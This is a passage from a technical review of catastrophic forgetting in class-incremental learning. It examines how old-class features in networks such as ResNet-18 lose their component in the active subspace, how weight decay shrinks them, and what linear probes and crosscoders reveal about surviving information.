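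The network can also assign individual images to the wrong task even when its features still separate the classes within each task. *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route* (Larue, 2026) reports that 57% of CIFAR-100 test images got their highest score from a class in the wrong task. The network had a buffer of 200 images and a simplex-shaped classifier that expands as new classes arrive.

### Measurements around a task switch

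In the main test of the hypothesis, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, without replay. Every 100 steps, they computed the active subspace from the classes being trained on at that point, projected the centred population mean of every class onto it, and averaged the lengths of these projections over the classes of each task. This gave one curve per task, including tasks the network had already trained on and tasks it had not yet seen.

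Shortly after each task switch, the projection of the previous task's classes dropped sharply to near zero. From then on, its curve was indistinguishable from those of the tasks still to come. The same happened with a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and with a ResNet-50 on CUB200, a dataset of 200 bird species. The ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs that includes birds, so the classes in later tasks were not entirely new to it.

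Part of the drop comes from how the projection is measured. At the switch, S becomes the span of the new classes' centred means, so the old classes' projection can fall before any of their features have moved. A small projection is also expected by chance, because a random direction in 512 dimensions has on average only 9/512 (1.8%) of its squared length in a nine-dimensional subspace. The near-zero projection is therefore weak evidence that training has pushed the old classes out of S.

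The comparison with unseen classes is more informative. If the network reused what it had learned about wolves to tell the new classes apart, wolves should keep a larger component in S than classes it had never trained on. On average, the old classes' components are no larger, which supports the hypothesis, but only for the averages. Old and unseen classes could still differ in other ways, since the projection ignores everything outside S, including any difference between wolves and foxes there.

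The experiment also differs slightly from the definition because it subtracts the global mean before projecting. The two agree if the global mean has no component in S, as in the example, where (1, 1, 1) is perpendicular to the triangle's plane.

The same pattern appeared when Lanzillotta and colleagues gave each task a separate head, which keeps new images from pushing down the old classes' logits. Old classes can therefore lose their component in S even without the suppression that a shared head causes.

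A second measurement concerns the relations between classes. After the second CIFAR-100 task, Lanzillotta and colleagues computed the dot product of every pair of centred population means for the ten classes of task 1 and the ten of task 2. Under neural collapse, each class mean should have the same dot product β with itself and −β/9 with each of the other nine in its task. The task 2 classes followed this pattern. The task 1 classes showed no structure, although training on task 1 should have arranged them in the same way. So the old simplex does not survive intact elsewhere in feature space. However, an irregular arrangement can still keep classes apart, so this result alone does not show how much a probe could recover.

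In *Degradation of Feature Space in Continual Learning*, Lanza, Pereira and colleagues (2026) also found a loss of regularity, using a different measure and kind of training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with losses that pull images of the same class together and push other images apart. As they divided the classes into more stages, the features generally spread less evenly over the available directions, though one of the four methods did not follow this trend. They used replay and measured all the classes together, so their results do not show whether the old classes in particular lose their positions in feature space.

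Similar classes are the most likely exception to orthogonality. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *BootOOD* that images from an unfamiliar class that resembles the trained ones may lie between the trained classes' directions. If the old task had contained tanks, with average features of (2, 0.5, 0.5), their average tractor logit would be 3 and the other two −1.5, so tanks would have a clear component in S. Wang and colleagues raise this as an objection to detectors that force unfamiliar data to be orthogonal, and they did not test it on forgotten classes. But it applies to CIFAR-100, which contains both tanks and tractors. In the projection experiment, each curve averages over all the classes of a task, and the classes are randomly divided into tasks in each run. A few old classes that resemble classes in the new task could therefore keep a substantial projection without raising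 the average much.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can have small features

The component in S can also become small because the whole feature vector shrinks, an effect already found in research on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) rotated handwritten digits by increasing angles and added increasing noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, then tracked the features through the layers of trained networks. In the later layers, the features became smaller as the images became less like the training data.

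Kang and colleagues trace the shrinkage to the weights. Each trained layer responds strongly to a small number of directions, and the features of familiar images lie along these directions more than those of unfamiliar images do. Each layer therefore passes on a smaller part of an unfamiliar image's features, and the losses multiply with depth. If each layer passed on 60% as much of an unfamiliar input as of a familiar one, about 13% as much would remain after four layers. Kang and colleagues prove a version of this for simplified deep networks, whose weight matrices become nearly one-dimensional as the networks get deeper and wider.

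When little of the input reaches the last layers, the biases dominate the output. Across eight datasets of images and text, Kang and colleagues found that predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the network.

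These were mostly shifted or altered images of classes the network knew, whereas class-incremental learning concerns unaltered images of classes that are no longer in the training data. If the tendency carries over to such images, the constant prediction would be a poor fit for the old classes. In every CIFAR-100 task after the first, each of the ten new classes makes up 10% of the training labels, and the old classes make up none. A wolf image with features near zero would then get a prediction spread over the ten new classes, with almost nothing for wolf. This is consistent with the gradients on the head, which lower the old classes' biases at every step.

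*Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts this finding for networks with high-dimensional inputs, and adds that softmax and normalisation layers keep their outputs bounded. In regression networks with low-dimensional inputs and no normalisation, however, outputs grow without limit as inputs move away from the training data. The outputs of image classifiers such as ResNet-18 converge instead. For language models, *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) links unfamiliar inputs to sparser features. This is a related but different property, since a vector with few non-zero entries can still have a large norm.

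Shrinkage and orthogonality affect the new classes' scores in the same way but affect the old classes very differently. With the fourth feature included, the wolf average is (1, 1, 1, 2) and the fox average could be (1, 1, 1, 0). Both are orthogonal to S but still two units apart. If weight decay then shrank both vectors to a tenth of their length, they would remain orthogonal to S, but the distance between them would fall to 0.2. A probe could still separate the two classes if the spread of their images had also shrunk.

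## What continued training does to old-class features

Once old classes have no average component in the active subspace S, any remaining difference between the average features of wolf and fox images lies outside S. Lanzillotta and colleagues derive that, during further training on new classes, the loss does not change this difference but weight decay shrinks it. The spread of old images inside S persists, and grows if the new class means move further apart.

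### How the loss and weight decay act outside S

The derivation starts at a step t₀, late in a task, when the head's weight vectors span the same subspace S as the centred class means. Because the weight vectors all lie in S, a small parameter change that moves the training images' features only in directions orthogonal to S changes neither the logits nor the loss. The slope of the loss along that parameter change is therefore zero, and gradient descent does not move the parameters that way. Lanzillotta and colleagues infer that from t₀ on, the loss changes features only inside S. S then stays fixed, although the class means can still move within it. In the example with tractors, tulips and bridges, the triangle can grow only within its plane.

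Weight decay acts on every parameter, whether or not the loss depends on it. To find its effect on the features, Lanzillotta and colleagues use the approximation φ(x) ≈ J(x)θ, where θ is the list of all the feature map's parameters and J(x) is the matrix of slopes of the features with respect to them. Multiplying every parameter by 1 − ηλ then multiplies the features by the same factor. Inside S, the loss can make up for this shrinkage. Outside S nothing does, so after s further steps

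h_⊥(t₀ + s) = vˢ h_⊥(t₀),  with v = 1 − ηλ

Without weight decay, v is 1 and this part of the features stays frozen.

### The mean fades but the spread remains

The average feature vector of an out-of-distribution class lies entirely outside S, so it shrinks by the factor v at each step and eventually reaches the origin. The feature vectors of individual images behave differently because they can have components in S that cancel out only in the average.

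One of the wolf images in the earlier example had features (2, 0.5, 0.5), while the class average was (1, 1, 1). The deviation is (1, −0.5, −0.5), which is half of the tractor's centred mean, (2, −1, −1). Lanzillotta and colleagues write every image's component in S as a combination of the new classes' centred means, and assume that the spread of the coefficients stays constant. If training makes the centred means longer, the deviations then grow in proportion. The total variance of an old class is therefore

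σ²(t₀ + s) = cβ + v²ˢ σ²_⊥(t₀)

Here β is the squared length of the centred means, c is a constant that depends on the class, and σ²_⊥ is the variance outside S. In the example β is 6 and the wolf images have a variance of 1.5 inside S, so c is 1/4. The assumption about the coefficients is strong, since the loss contains no old images and does nothing to keep their coefficients stable.

The paper defines β as the length of the centred means in one place and as the squared length in its table of notation. The formula needs the squared length because variance is a squared quantity, so β doubles if the centred means become 41% longer.

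### The signal-to-noise ratio

To measure how well the features separate two old classes, Lanzillotta and colleagues divide the squared distance between the class means by the sum of the two classes' total variances:

SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Let D² be the squared distance between the means at t₀, V the two classes' combined variance outside S at t₀, and C the sum of their constants c. Substituting the results above gives

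SNR = v²ˢ D² / (Cβ + v²ˢ V) = (D²/V) / (1 + Cβ / (V v²ˢ))

The paper omits the constants and gives this as a ratio that scales like 1 / (β/v²ˢ + 1). The ratio falls if β grows or v²ˢ shrinks.

Weight decay therefore has two opposite effects. It reduces v²ˢ, which weakens the difference between the old means. It also limits β. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, so without a penalty on the weights, the new classes' means could keep moving apart.

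### The calculation with real training settings

At the CIFAR-100 settings given earlier, v is 0.99999 and one task takes about 15,600 steps. If decay acted throughout, the old means would shrink to 86% of their length during one later task, and the squared distance between them would fall to 73%. After nine later tasks, 6% of the squared distance would remain.

The wolf and fox averages from the previous section, (1, 1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 0), show how this affects the SNR. The squared distance between them is 4. Suppose each class has a variance of 1.5 inside S, as above, and 0.5 in the fourth feature, and that β does not change.

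| Later tasks | Squared distance | Variance inside S | Variance outside S | SNR | SNR outside S only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.93 | 3.00 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 0.24 | 3.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 4.00 |

If β doubled during the first later task, the SNR would fall to 0.44 instead of 0.78. Over one task, weight decay raises the SNR only if it keeps β at least 27% lower than it would be without weight decay. Over nine tasks, it must keep β at least 94% lower, because the losses outside S compound.

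These percentages assume that the network is in the collapsed state from the first step of each task and that S stays the same for all nine tasks. Neither assumption holds in real training. The alignment takes time to develop, which leaves fewer steps for the decay described here. S changes with every new set of classes, so a direction that lies outside S during task 2 may lie inside it during task 3, when the loss can overwrite it. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 6%.

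The result also varies greatly between the paper's own experiments. The table applies the same formula to each, with about 600 training images per task for CUB200. The vision transformer uses the optimiser AdamW, which shrinks the weights by the same factor, 1 − ηλ, at each step.

| Network and data | η × λ | Steps per task | Squared distance left after one later task | After nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
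| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.00001 | 15,600 | 73% | 6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.00001 | 31,250 | 54% | 0.4% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, CUB200 | 0.000003 | 1,500 | 99% | 92% |
| Pretrained vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.00000001 | 780 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Weight decay can hardly affect the two pretrained networks this way, because they train for fewer steps at lower learning rates. Any substantial loss in their old-class features would need another explanation.

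### A falling ratio does not always mean lost information

In the wolf and fox example, the SNR outside S stays at 4 while the overall SNR falls from 1 to 0.08. Weight decay shrinks the distance between the means and the spread around them by the same factor, so the two classes overlap in the fourth feature no more than before. A linear classifier that gives the directions in S zero weight and uses only that feature would separate wolves from foxes as well after nine tasks as at the start.

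The SNR misses this because it adds up the variance in all directions, including those in which the two means do not differ. Lanzillotta and colleagues use it as a lower bound on the Mahalanobis distance, which takes direction into account:

d² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) ≥ SNR

Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. For two bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes with equal covariance, this distance determines the lowest error rate that any linear classifier can reach. In the example, d² is 4 in every row of the table. Under the theorem's assumptions, uniform shrinkage outside S cannot make d² fall towards zero, because the means differ only outside S. The lower bound can therefore fall to zero while the classes remain just as separable.

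The shrinkage can still matter in practice. The probe that Lanzillotta and colleagues use penalises large weights, and it needs larger weights to read smaller features. Small features are also easier for later training to swamp. Masip and colleagues make a related point about the patterns in their simplified model. They measure how cleanly a linear readout can recover pattern i, with direction d_i, by its allocated capacity:

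C_i = (d_i · d_i)² / Σ_j (d_i · d_j)²

If a pattern's direction is perpendicular to all the others, its capacity is 1 at any length above zero. If two patterns have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, each has a capacity of 0.8, and halving the length of one reduces its capacity to 0.5. Fading therefore reduces a pattern's capacity when the pattern overlaps with others that have not faded.

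In *Learning to Forget*, Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) treat weight decay as a way to discard old knowledge and make room for new. They object that the usual fixed rate removes stable and outdated knowledge equally, so they learn a separate rate for each parameter. But they apply this method to a network's final layer, while the shrinkage in the theorem happens in the layers below.

### Whether the proof covers old images

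The claim that the loss acts only inside S is the weakest step in the derivation. The gradient of the loss is an average over the n training images:

∇L = (1/n) Σ_i J(x_i)ᵀ Wᵀ r_i

The rows of W are the head's weight vectors, and r_i lists the errors p_k − t_k for image i. The product Wᵀr_i is a sum of weight vectors, so it lies in S. For small steps, gradient descent changes the features of an old image x′ by

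Δφ(x′) = −(η/n) Σ_i J(x′) J(x_i)ᵀ Wᵀ r_i

The matrix J(x′)J(x_i)ᵀ, called a kernel, describes how a parameter change that moves the features of one image also moves those of another. The old image's features change only within S if every such kernel maps vectors in S to vectors in S, but the paper does not show that the kernels have this property for old images.

The proof excludes parameter changes that move the training features only outside S, but not changes that move them both inside and outside S, which can lower the loss. Suppose an early layer has a filter for rough textures, and both the tractor feature and the fourth feature, which separates wolves from foxes, depend on it. When training strengthens the filter to raise the tractor logit, the fourth feature changes too, including for wolf images. Training does not correct this change because the new weight vectors give that feature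 no weight.

The claim does hold for old images in the simplified model of Masip and colleagues, where only the directions of the patterns change. If f(x) lists the strengths of the patterns in image x, the kernel is the number f(x′) · f(x_i) times the identity matrix, so every change lies along the head's weight vectors. The result no longer follows if the model gets a second layer. If φ(x) = A B f(x) and both matrices are trainable, the kernel is

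(B f(x′) · B f(x_i)) I + (f(x′) · f(x_i)) A Aᵀ

The first term keeps vectors in S, but the second can move them out of S. One exception is when A produces only vectors in S, but then the features have no part outside S to preserve.

Masip and colleagues found that depth makes forgetting worse. They trained the model on five artificial tasks, with 80 patterns represented in 20 dimensions, and then added more linear layers. With more than one layer, the model forgot even when the tasks had no patterns in common. In that case, the old patterns became stronger, and the old readouts apparently no longer matched them. When tasks shared patterns but relied on different ones, depth severely reduced the old patterns' capacity.

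In the same paper, Masip and colleagues also trained a more realistic network, a vision transformer, with a separate head for each task and no weight decay. The most important patterns became stronger during their own task and then faded substantially during later ones. Without weight decay, the fading must have come from the loss. This does not directly refute the theorem, because the old patterns were still active on new images and may have had components in the new S.

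Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, use the same kind of kernel to predict how new training changes a network's outputs on old inputs. Their formula is exact for squared-error training with a frozen feature map and a linear head, and the predicted and actual changes agreed almost perfectly in direction. This case does not test whether features stay fixed outside S, because the features are frozen. When the features train too, the formula is only a local approximation around the old parameters. Hidekel and Raviv also found that one to six directions accounted for 50–90% of the change in the old outputs on split versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those directions come from the old task's kernel, so this is not evidence that feature changes stay within the new task's S.

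The kernel also changes as the features train. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) expands forgetting in very wide networks as a series, in which the leading term assumes a fixed kernel and later terms account for feature learning. The expansion is valid only when feature learning is weak, so it may not describe forgetting in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

### Two further approximations

The shrinkage factor for weight decay is also approximate. In a plain network without biases or normalisation, shrinkage compounds across layers. Shrinking the weights of two layers by 1% each shrinks their output by about 2%, so with L layers the features shrink at L times the rate in the theorem. ResNet-18 has normalisation layers, which cancel changes in the scale of the weights just before them. The theorem's factor is about right for ResNet-18 if weight decay also applies to the normalisation layers'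 scale and shift parameters. Otherwise, the features need not shrink at all.

With a shared head, the theorem also requires the old classes' weight vectors to lie in S, since they still take part in the softmax. Training on one task may end before these vectors reach their end state. The gradient can therefore push features along the old weight vectors and outside S until the network gives the old classes almost no probability on new images.

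### Growing class means and the starting size of the head

The SNR formula predicts more forgetting if β grows, and Lanzillotta and colleagues found such growth. On CIFAR-100, the average length of the centred means, over all classes seen so far, rose from task to task in class-incremental learning and with separate heads. It stayed stable in domain-incremental learning, where the network keeps the same outputs throughout.

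They suspected that the class means grew because of the way the head expands. Each task adds new weight vectors with small random values, but training has already made the old vectors much longer. To test this, they scaled the new vectors to the average length of the old ones, keeping the new vectors' random directions. The class means then stopped growing, which supports their explanation.

However, final forgetting and test accuracy hardly changed. If β had been an important cause of forgetting in these runs, stopping its growth should have helped. The result fits the objection that a linear classifier can ignore the extra variance inside S. Other possible explanations are that β grew too little to matter, or that most of the damage happened before the network reached the collapsed state.

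### The first steps after a task switch

Lanzillotta and colleagues acknowledge that their theory neglects early training, which they think is probably central to the onset of forgetting. One of their measurements also suggests that early training matters. Shrinking all the old means by the same factor would preserve the angles between them, so if the task 1 simplex lay mostly outside the new S, it should survive as a smaller simplex. After task 2, however, the task 1 means showed no simplex structure. Either the early steps had disrupted it, perhaps because the new classes took over the same directions, or the loss continued to act outside S.

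Several studies have tracked old-task accuracy through this early phase and found that it often drops sharply after a switch, then partly recovers. This pattern is called the stability gap. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the drop comes from the head. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with 2,000 stored images and tested it after every pass over the data. They compared the network's head with a nearest-mean classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closest average features. For this comparison, they recomputed the averages from all the training images seen so far. The table gives the largest drop in an old task's accuracy during a new task, as a share of its accuracy before the switch.

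| Data and number of tasks | Network's own head | Nearest-mean classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 54.0% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet-100, 5 tasks | 61.6% | 28.8% |
| ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | 49.2% | 12.1% |

Both classifiers use the same features, so most of the drop is shallow forgetting. But the stored images help preserve the features and make the recovery possible. Without replay, the features may degrade more in the early phase, and the network has no old images to repair the damage with. Łapacz and colleagues leave training without stored images to future work.

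They also tried training only the new part of the head for a few passes before letting the feature map change. This should reduce the initial errors and so make the first updates to the features smaller, but it did not help. Like Lanzillotta and colleagues' result with a length-matched head, this suggests that a better starting point for the head is not enough to prevent forgetting.

The optimiser also contributes to the drop. Many optimisers use momentum, a running average of past gradients, which keeps pushing the parameters in the old direction after the task changes. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports that the drops were clearest with Adam and with momentum-based gradient descent, and that resetting the running averages at the switch often reduced them. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found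 sharp drops even when an agent trained on all its tasks so far, so missing old data cannot be the whole explanation. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a much smaller drop when the new task's loss is phased in alongside replay.

In *STABLE*, Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained vision transformer without replay on 100 tasks of two classes each from ImageNet-R, a dataset of unusual renditions of everyday objects. They froze the original weights and trained only small added modules. After each switch to a new task, the distance between the current parameters and those from the end of the previous task rose sharply in the first few passes. They also measured how much the margin between the correct class's score and the next-highest score shrank on old images. In the three tasks they examined, this shrinkage closely tracked forgetting,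 with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

Their optimiser pulls the parameters back when they move too far from the previous solution, and relaxes the pull once they return. Final accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 0.7% for ordinary Adam. Resetting Adam's running averages at each switch left accuracy at 0.8%. The classifier in these runs relied on class averages computed when each class was new, so a shift in the features could cause errors even if the classes remained separable. The results therefore show that limiting parameter movement after a switch can prevent forgetting at the output, but they do not measure how much of the old classes' separability Adam had destroyed.

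## How much information about old classes survives

After a network is trained on new classes, a linear probe on its features usually recognises the old classes far better than the network's own output does. The features may still contain what the network learned about the old classes, in a form its output layer can no longer use. Alternatively, that knowledge may be gone, and the probe may rely on general features that any network trained on similar photographs would have. Distinguishing these explanations requires a comparison with a network that never learned the old classes, which the first probe studies did not include.

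### Early probe studies

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks by plain finetuning, with a separate head for each task. Accuracy on task 1 fell from 82.2% to 20.8% after the last task, but a probe still reached 64.8%. A network four times as wide had nearly the same output accuracy (21.2%) but higher probe accuracy (70.5%).

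A shorter experiment used CIFAR-10 split into two tasks. Training on task 2 lowered output accuracy on task 1 from about 85% to 64%, but lowered probe accuracy only from 85.8% to 80.1%. The accuracy of probes on earlier parts of the network rose or fell by little more than a point, so most of the damage was in the last block of layers. Davari and colleagues concluded that finetuning often does little harm to the features.

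Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, objected that a small drop means little if there was little to lose. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, again with separate heads. Probe accuracy on a task rose before the network had trained on it, because earlier tasks had already taught it useful features. They therefore divide the drop by what training on the task had added:

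relative forgetting = (A*_jj − A*_ij) / (A*_jj − A*_(j−1)j)

Suppose training on task 6 raises output accuracy from 20% (chance among five classes) to 85%, and probe accuracy from 70% to 85%. Later tasks lower the two figures to 25% and 71%. The output has lost 60 points and the probe only 14, but relative forgetting, the share of the gain that is lost, is 92% for the output and 93% for the probe. In the experiments, too, nearly all of the gain disappeared from both the features and the output, except for the first few tasks.

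### Networks that never learned the classes

For task 1, probe accuracy stayed well above its starting point. Hess and colleagues suspected that later tasks kept teaching the network the same general features, so it did not have to remember them. To test this, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task removed, and subtracted its probe accuracy on that task from the first network's. The table gives this difference, in percentage points, for five of the nine tasks they tested.

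| Task | Right after training on it | After all 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 15.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 13.2 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 15.3 | 1.2 |

Over the nine tasks, the average advantage fell from 15.4 points to 1.0. All nine final differences are positive, but six are no larger than their standard errors. The second network had also trained on one fewer task, which alone could make its features slightly worse. So very little of what a probe recovers at the end seems to be memory of the task itself.

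This result supports the hypothesis of Lanzillotta and colleagues. The exclusion test is in one respect stricter than their projection experiment, because a probe can use every direction in feature space, while the projection experiment compared forgotten and unseen classes only inside the active subspace S. But Lanzillotta and colleagues also attribute the probe's remaining success to a signal from the old classes that persists outside S. If a network that never saw the classes scores almost as well, most of that signal cannot come from having learned them.

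Weight decay can hardly have caused the loss of information about old classes, so training to minimize the loss on new tasks must have caused nearly all of it. Hess and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.0005, with about 1,000 steps per task. At the rate given by the decay theorem, the squared distance between two old class means would shrink by about 0.1% during one later task and by less than 2% over 18 tasks.

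The lost information was also somewhat useful for learning a new task. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each task, joined the features of all the copies, and trained a probe on a twentieth task that none of the copies had seen. Compared with an untrained network, the joined features raised accuracy by 36.5 points and the final network's features alone by 24.9. Much of the joined features' advantage over the final network remained after they were compressed to the size of a single network's features. The final network had at some point learned everything the copies had, so the difference comes from what it had since forgotten.

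A never-learned baseline is just as useful in research on deliberate forgetting. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 and a second network without one of the ten classes. A probe on the first network recognised 98.2% of that class's images, and a probe on the second recognised 45.1%. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

Two details probably exaggerate the gap between 98.2% and 45.1%. The figures are for the class's training images, which the first network had already learned to fit. The probe also trained for only ten passes at a low learning rate, which may be too little to use all the relevant information in the second network's features. Both networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, so the 45.1% reflects that pretraining as well as training on the other nine classes.

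A probe score at the baseline does not prove that no information about a class is left. Yong, Ong and Chan applied SCRUB, a method for making a network forget chosen data, and the probe then scored 46.0%, almost the same as for the retrained network. They also compared the networks' features using a similarity index from 0 to 1. On images of the forgotten class, the similarity between retrained networks was 0.80, but the similarity between SCRUB's network and the retrained networks was only 0.52. Finetuning could leave similar traces that a linear classifier cannot use.

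### Patterns that fade, turn and overlap

A probe gives one number for a whole task and does not show how the features changed. Masip and colleagues instead follow individual patterns. In their feature-reader model, the simplified model described earlier, each pattern has a direction d_i in feature space, and training can change the length or angle of d_i.

When a pattern's direction gets shorter, the pattern becomes fainter, which is called fading. When the direction turns towards another pattern's direction, the two overlap. Both changes can lower the pattern's allocated capacity, the measure introduced in the previous section, and later layers cannot make up for that loss. If the direction changes without losing capacity, the old readout (the weight vector that used the pattern) no longer fits, but retraining the head can repair this.

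With squared error and a single new readout w, one step on the new task changes the direction of pattern i by

Δd_i = −η (Σ_j γ_j M_ij − β_i) w

Here γ_j = w · d_j measures how much the readout relies on pattern j, and M_ij = E[f_i f_j] measures how often patterns i and j occur together. β_i = E[y f_i] measures how well pattern i predicts the new target y. The model's output ŷ is the sum of γ_j f_j over all patterns, so the bracket equals E[(ŷ − y) f_i], the average error weighted by how strongly pattern i is present.

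In the best case, the new task uses none of the old patterns, and their directions do not change. In the worst case in this analysis, the tasks share patterns, but the patterns' roles differ between them.

Suppose asphalt, from the earlier example, has direction (1, 0) after task 1. The old readout is also (1, 0), so it receives a signal of 1. For simplicity, we keep the new readout fixed at (0.6, 0.8). If asphalt is the only pattern in the new images and always has strength 1, training moves its direction along the new readout until their dot product equals the average target.

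| Role of asphalt in the new task | Average target | Final direction | Length | Signal at the old readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same role | 1 | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Uninformative | 0 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Reversed role | −1 | (0.04, −1.28) | 1.28 | 0.04 |

When asphalt's role is reversed, the old readout receives almost no signal, although the pattern is stronger than before and a new readout could recover it. When asphalt is uninformative, the old readout still receives a fair signal, but the pattern has faded.

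In the five-task version of the model described earlier, Masip and colleagues varied how many patterns the tasks shared and whether those patterns kept their roles. Performance on the old tasks barely fell when the tasks shared no patterns. When they shared all patterns, it fell by 21% of the original score if the roles stayed the same, 33% if they were reversed, and 36% if the old patterns became uninformative. Reversing the roles was therefore not quite the worst case in practice. Masip and colleagues suggest that this is because nothing in training preserves an uninformative pattern.

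Retrained probes show how much of this loss a new head could repair. When roles stayed the same, probes lost almost nothing. The pattern directions had become 44% longer, so the old readouts no longer matched their scale. When roles were reversed, the directions had grown by the same amount, but probes lost 16%, apparently because the patterns had shifted relative to one another and signals that used to cancel now interfered.

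Forgetting in the model also grew with the number of readouts, because more readouts leave fewer directions in which an old pattern is unaffected. This effect may be weaker in a large network. The five readouts for each task can span five of the model's 20 dimensions, while the ten new classes in the CIFAR-100 runs span only nine of ResNet-18's 512.

### Fading in a vision transformer

The patterns in a trained network are not known in advance, so Masip and colleagues look for them with a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each feature vector from a few entries in a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry corresponds to one recognisable pattern. A crosscoder does this for several versions of a network at once. It assigns each image the same pattern strengths in every version but learns a separate direction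 for each pattern in each version, which makes it possible to track a pattern's length and angle from task to task.

They applied it to the vision transformer described earlier, using a dictionary of 192 patterns for its 128 features, with at most six active for any input. With separate heads, the important patterns of old tasks faded, but their overlap changed little. These patterns stayed active on images from later tasks but predicted different things there, as in the model's worst case.

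Masip and colleagues tested whether outdated readouts caused the forgetting by rebuilding each old head from the current directions of its patterns, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on task 1 (dogs and trucks), which shares patterns with task 2 (cats and cars), but helped the other tasks only marginally. They conclude that fading was the main cause of forgetting in this experiment.

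Equal fading of all the patterns would not by itself explain why the rebuilt head failed, because the larger of two logits would still be larger. Either the fainter patterns were lost among others that overlapped them, or the crosscoder missed part of what the original head used. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary because crosscoders only approximate a network's patterns and can find different ones in different runs.

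These runs used no weight decay, so the cause may be the uninformative case in the table above, where the loss alone shortens the direction. Masip and colleagues suggest another possible cause in deep networks. All the layers that compute a pattern have to stay coordinated to keep its direction, but a change in any one of them can weaken the pattern.

The directions shortened less sharply in the single-head runs, where overlap seemed to grow, so fading may be less dominant in class-incremental learning than the main experiment suggests. In the network with separate heads, the patterns in two earlier layers became stronger and gained capacity as tasks accumulated. This goes further than Davari and colleagues, who used probes and found earlier layers mostly unchanged.

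### Concepts that return after a linear map

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues study a related question at a finer level than whole classes. Right after a ResNet-18 learns a task, they train a sparse autoencoder on its features. The autoencoder's dictionary entries, which they call concepts, serve as a fixed reference for that task. A concept counts as active if its strength exceeds its own average on at least 5% of the task's training images.

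After further training, the researchers pass the old images through the network and check which concepts are still active. They also use the old training images to fit a linear map from the new features back to the old ones, then apply the map to test images and check again. If a missing concept returns after mapping, the new features still contained it in another form. For concepts that do not return, they test whether a linear classifier can predict from the new features where the concept used to be active.

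The table compares finetuning with three methods that limit forgetting, showing accuracy on the first of two CIFAR-10 tasks when the task number is supplied. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to parameters that mattered for old tasks. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to keep giving the outputs it gave for the new images before it was trained on them. The third method is DER++, the replay method mentioned earlier.

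| Method | After task 1 | After task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 93.3% | 66.9% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% |

Finetuning and EWC deactivated the largest share of concepts. The linear map reactivated many inactive concepts, and almost all of them with LwF on two tasks from Tiny-ImageNet. It also restored most of the accuracy of classifiers fitted to the old features, though the recovery was complete only for LwF.

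Concepts lost under EWC were easier to predict from the new features than those lost under finetuning or DER++. DER++ thus protected the outputs better than EWC but preserved less detail in the features. EWC also started from a much weaker network, so part of its advantage could come from having learned less to begin with.

Over ten Tiny-ImageNet tasks, more concepts became inactive as training continued. The inactive concepts also became harder to predict with finetuning and DER++, but their predictability hardly changed with LwF. Hess and colleagues also found that LwF kept some information specific to an old task, using a network that had never seen the task as a comparison.

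Filus and colleagues found no lost concepts, but they count a concept as lost only if the linear map does not recover it and the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is exactly zero. A classifier that always predicts "present" for a concept found in 20% of the images has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.33. A score above zero therefore doesn't show that the features still contain the concept.

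The study also has no baseline network that never trained on the old task. A linear map fitted on thousands of old images might recover many of the same concepts from such a network. The study does establish that much of the change in the features is close to linear, but it leaves open how much of the recovered information came from training on the old task.

### Similar and dissimilar tasks

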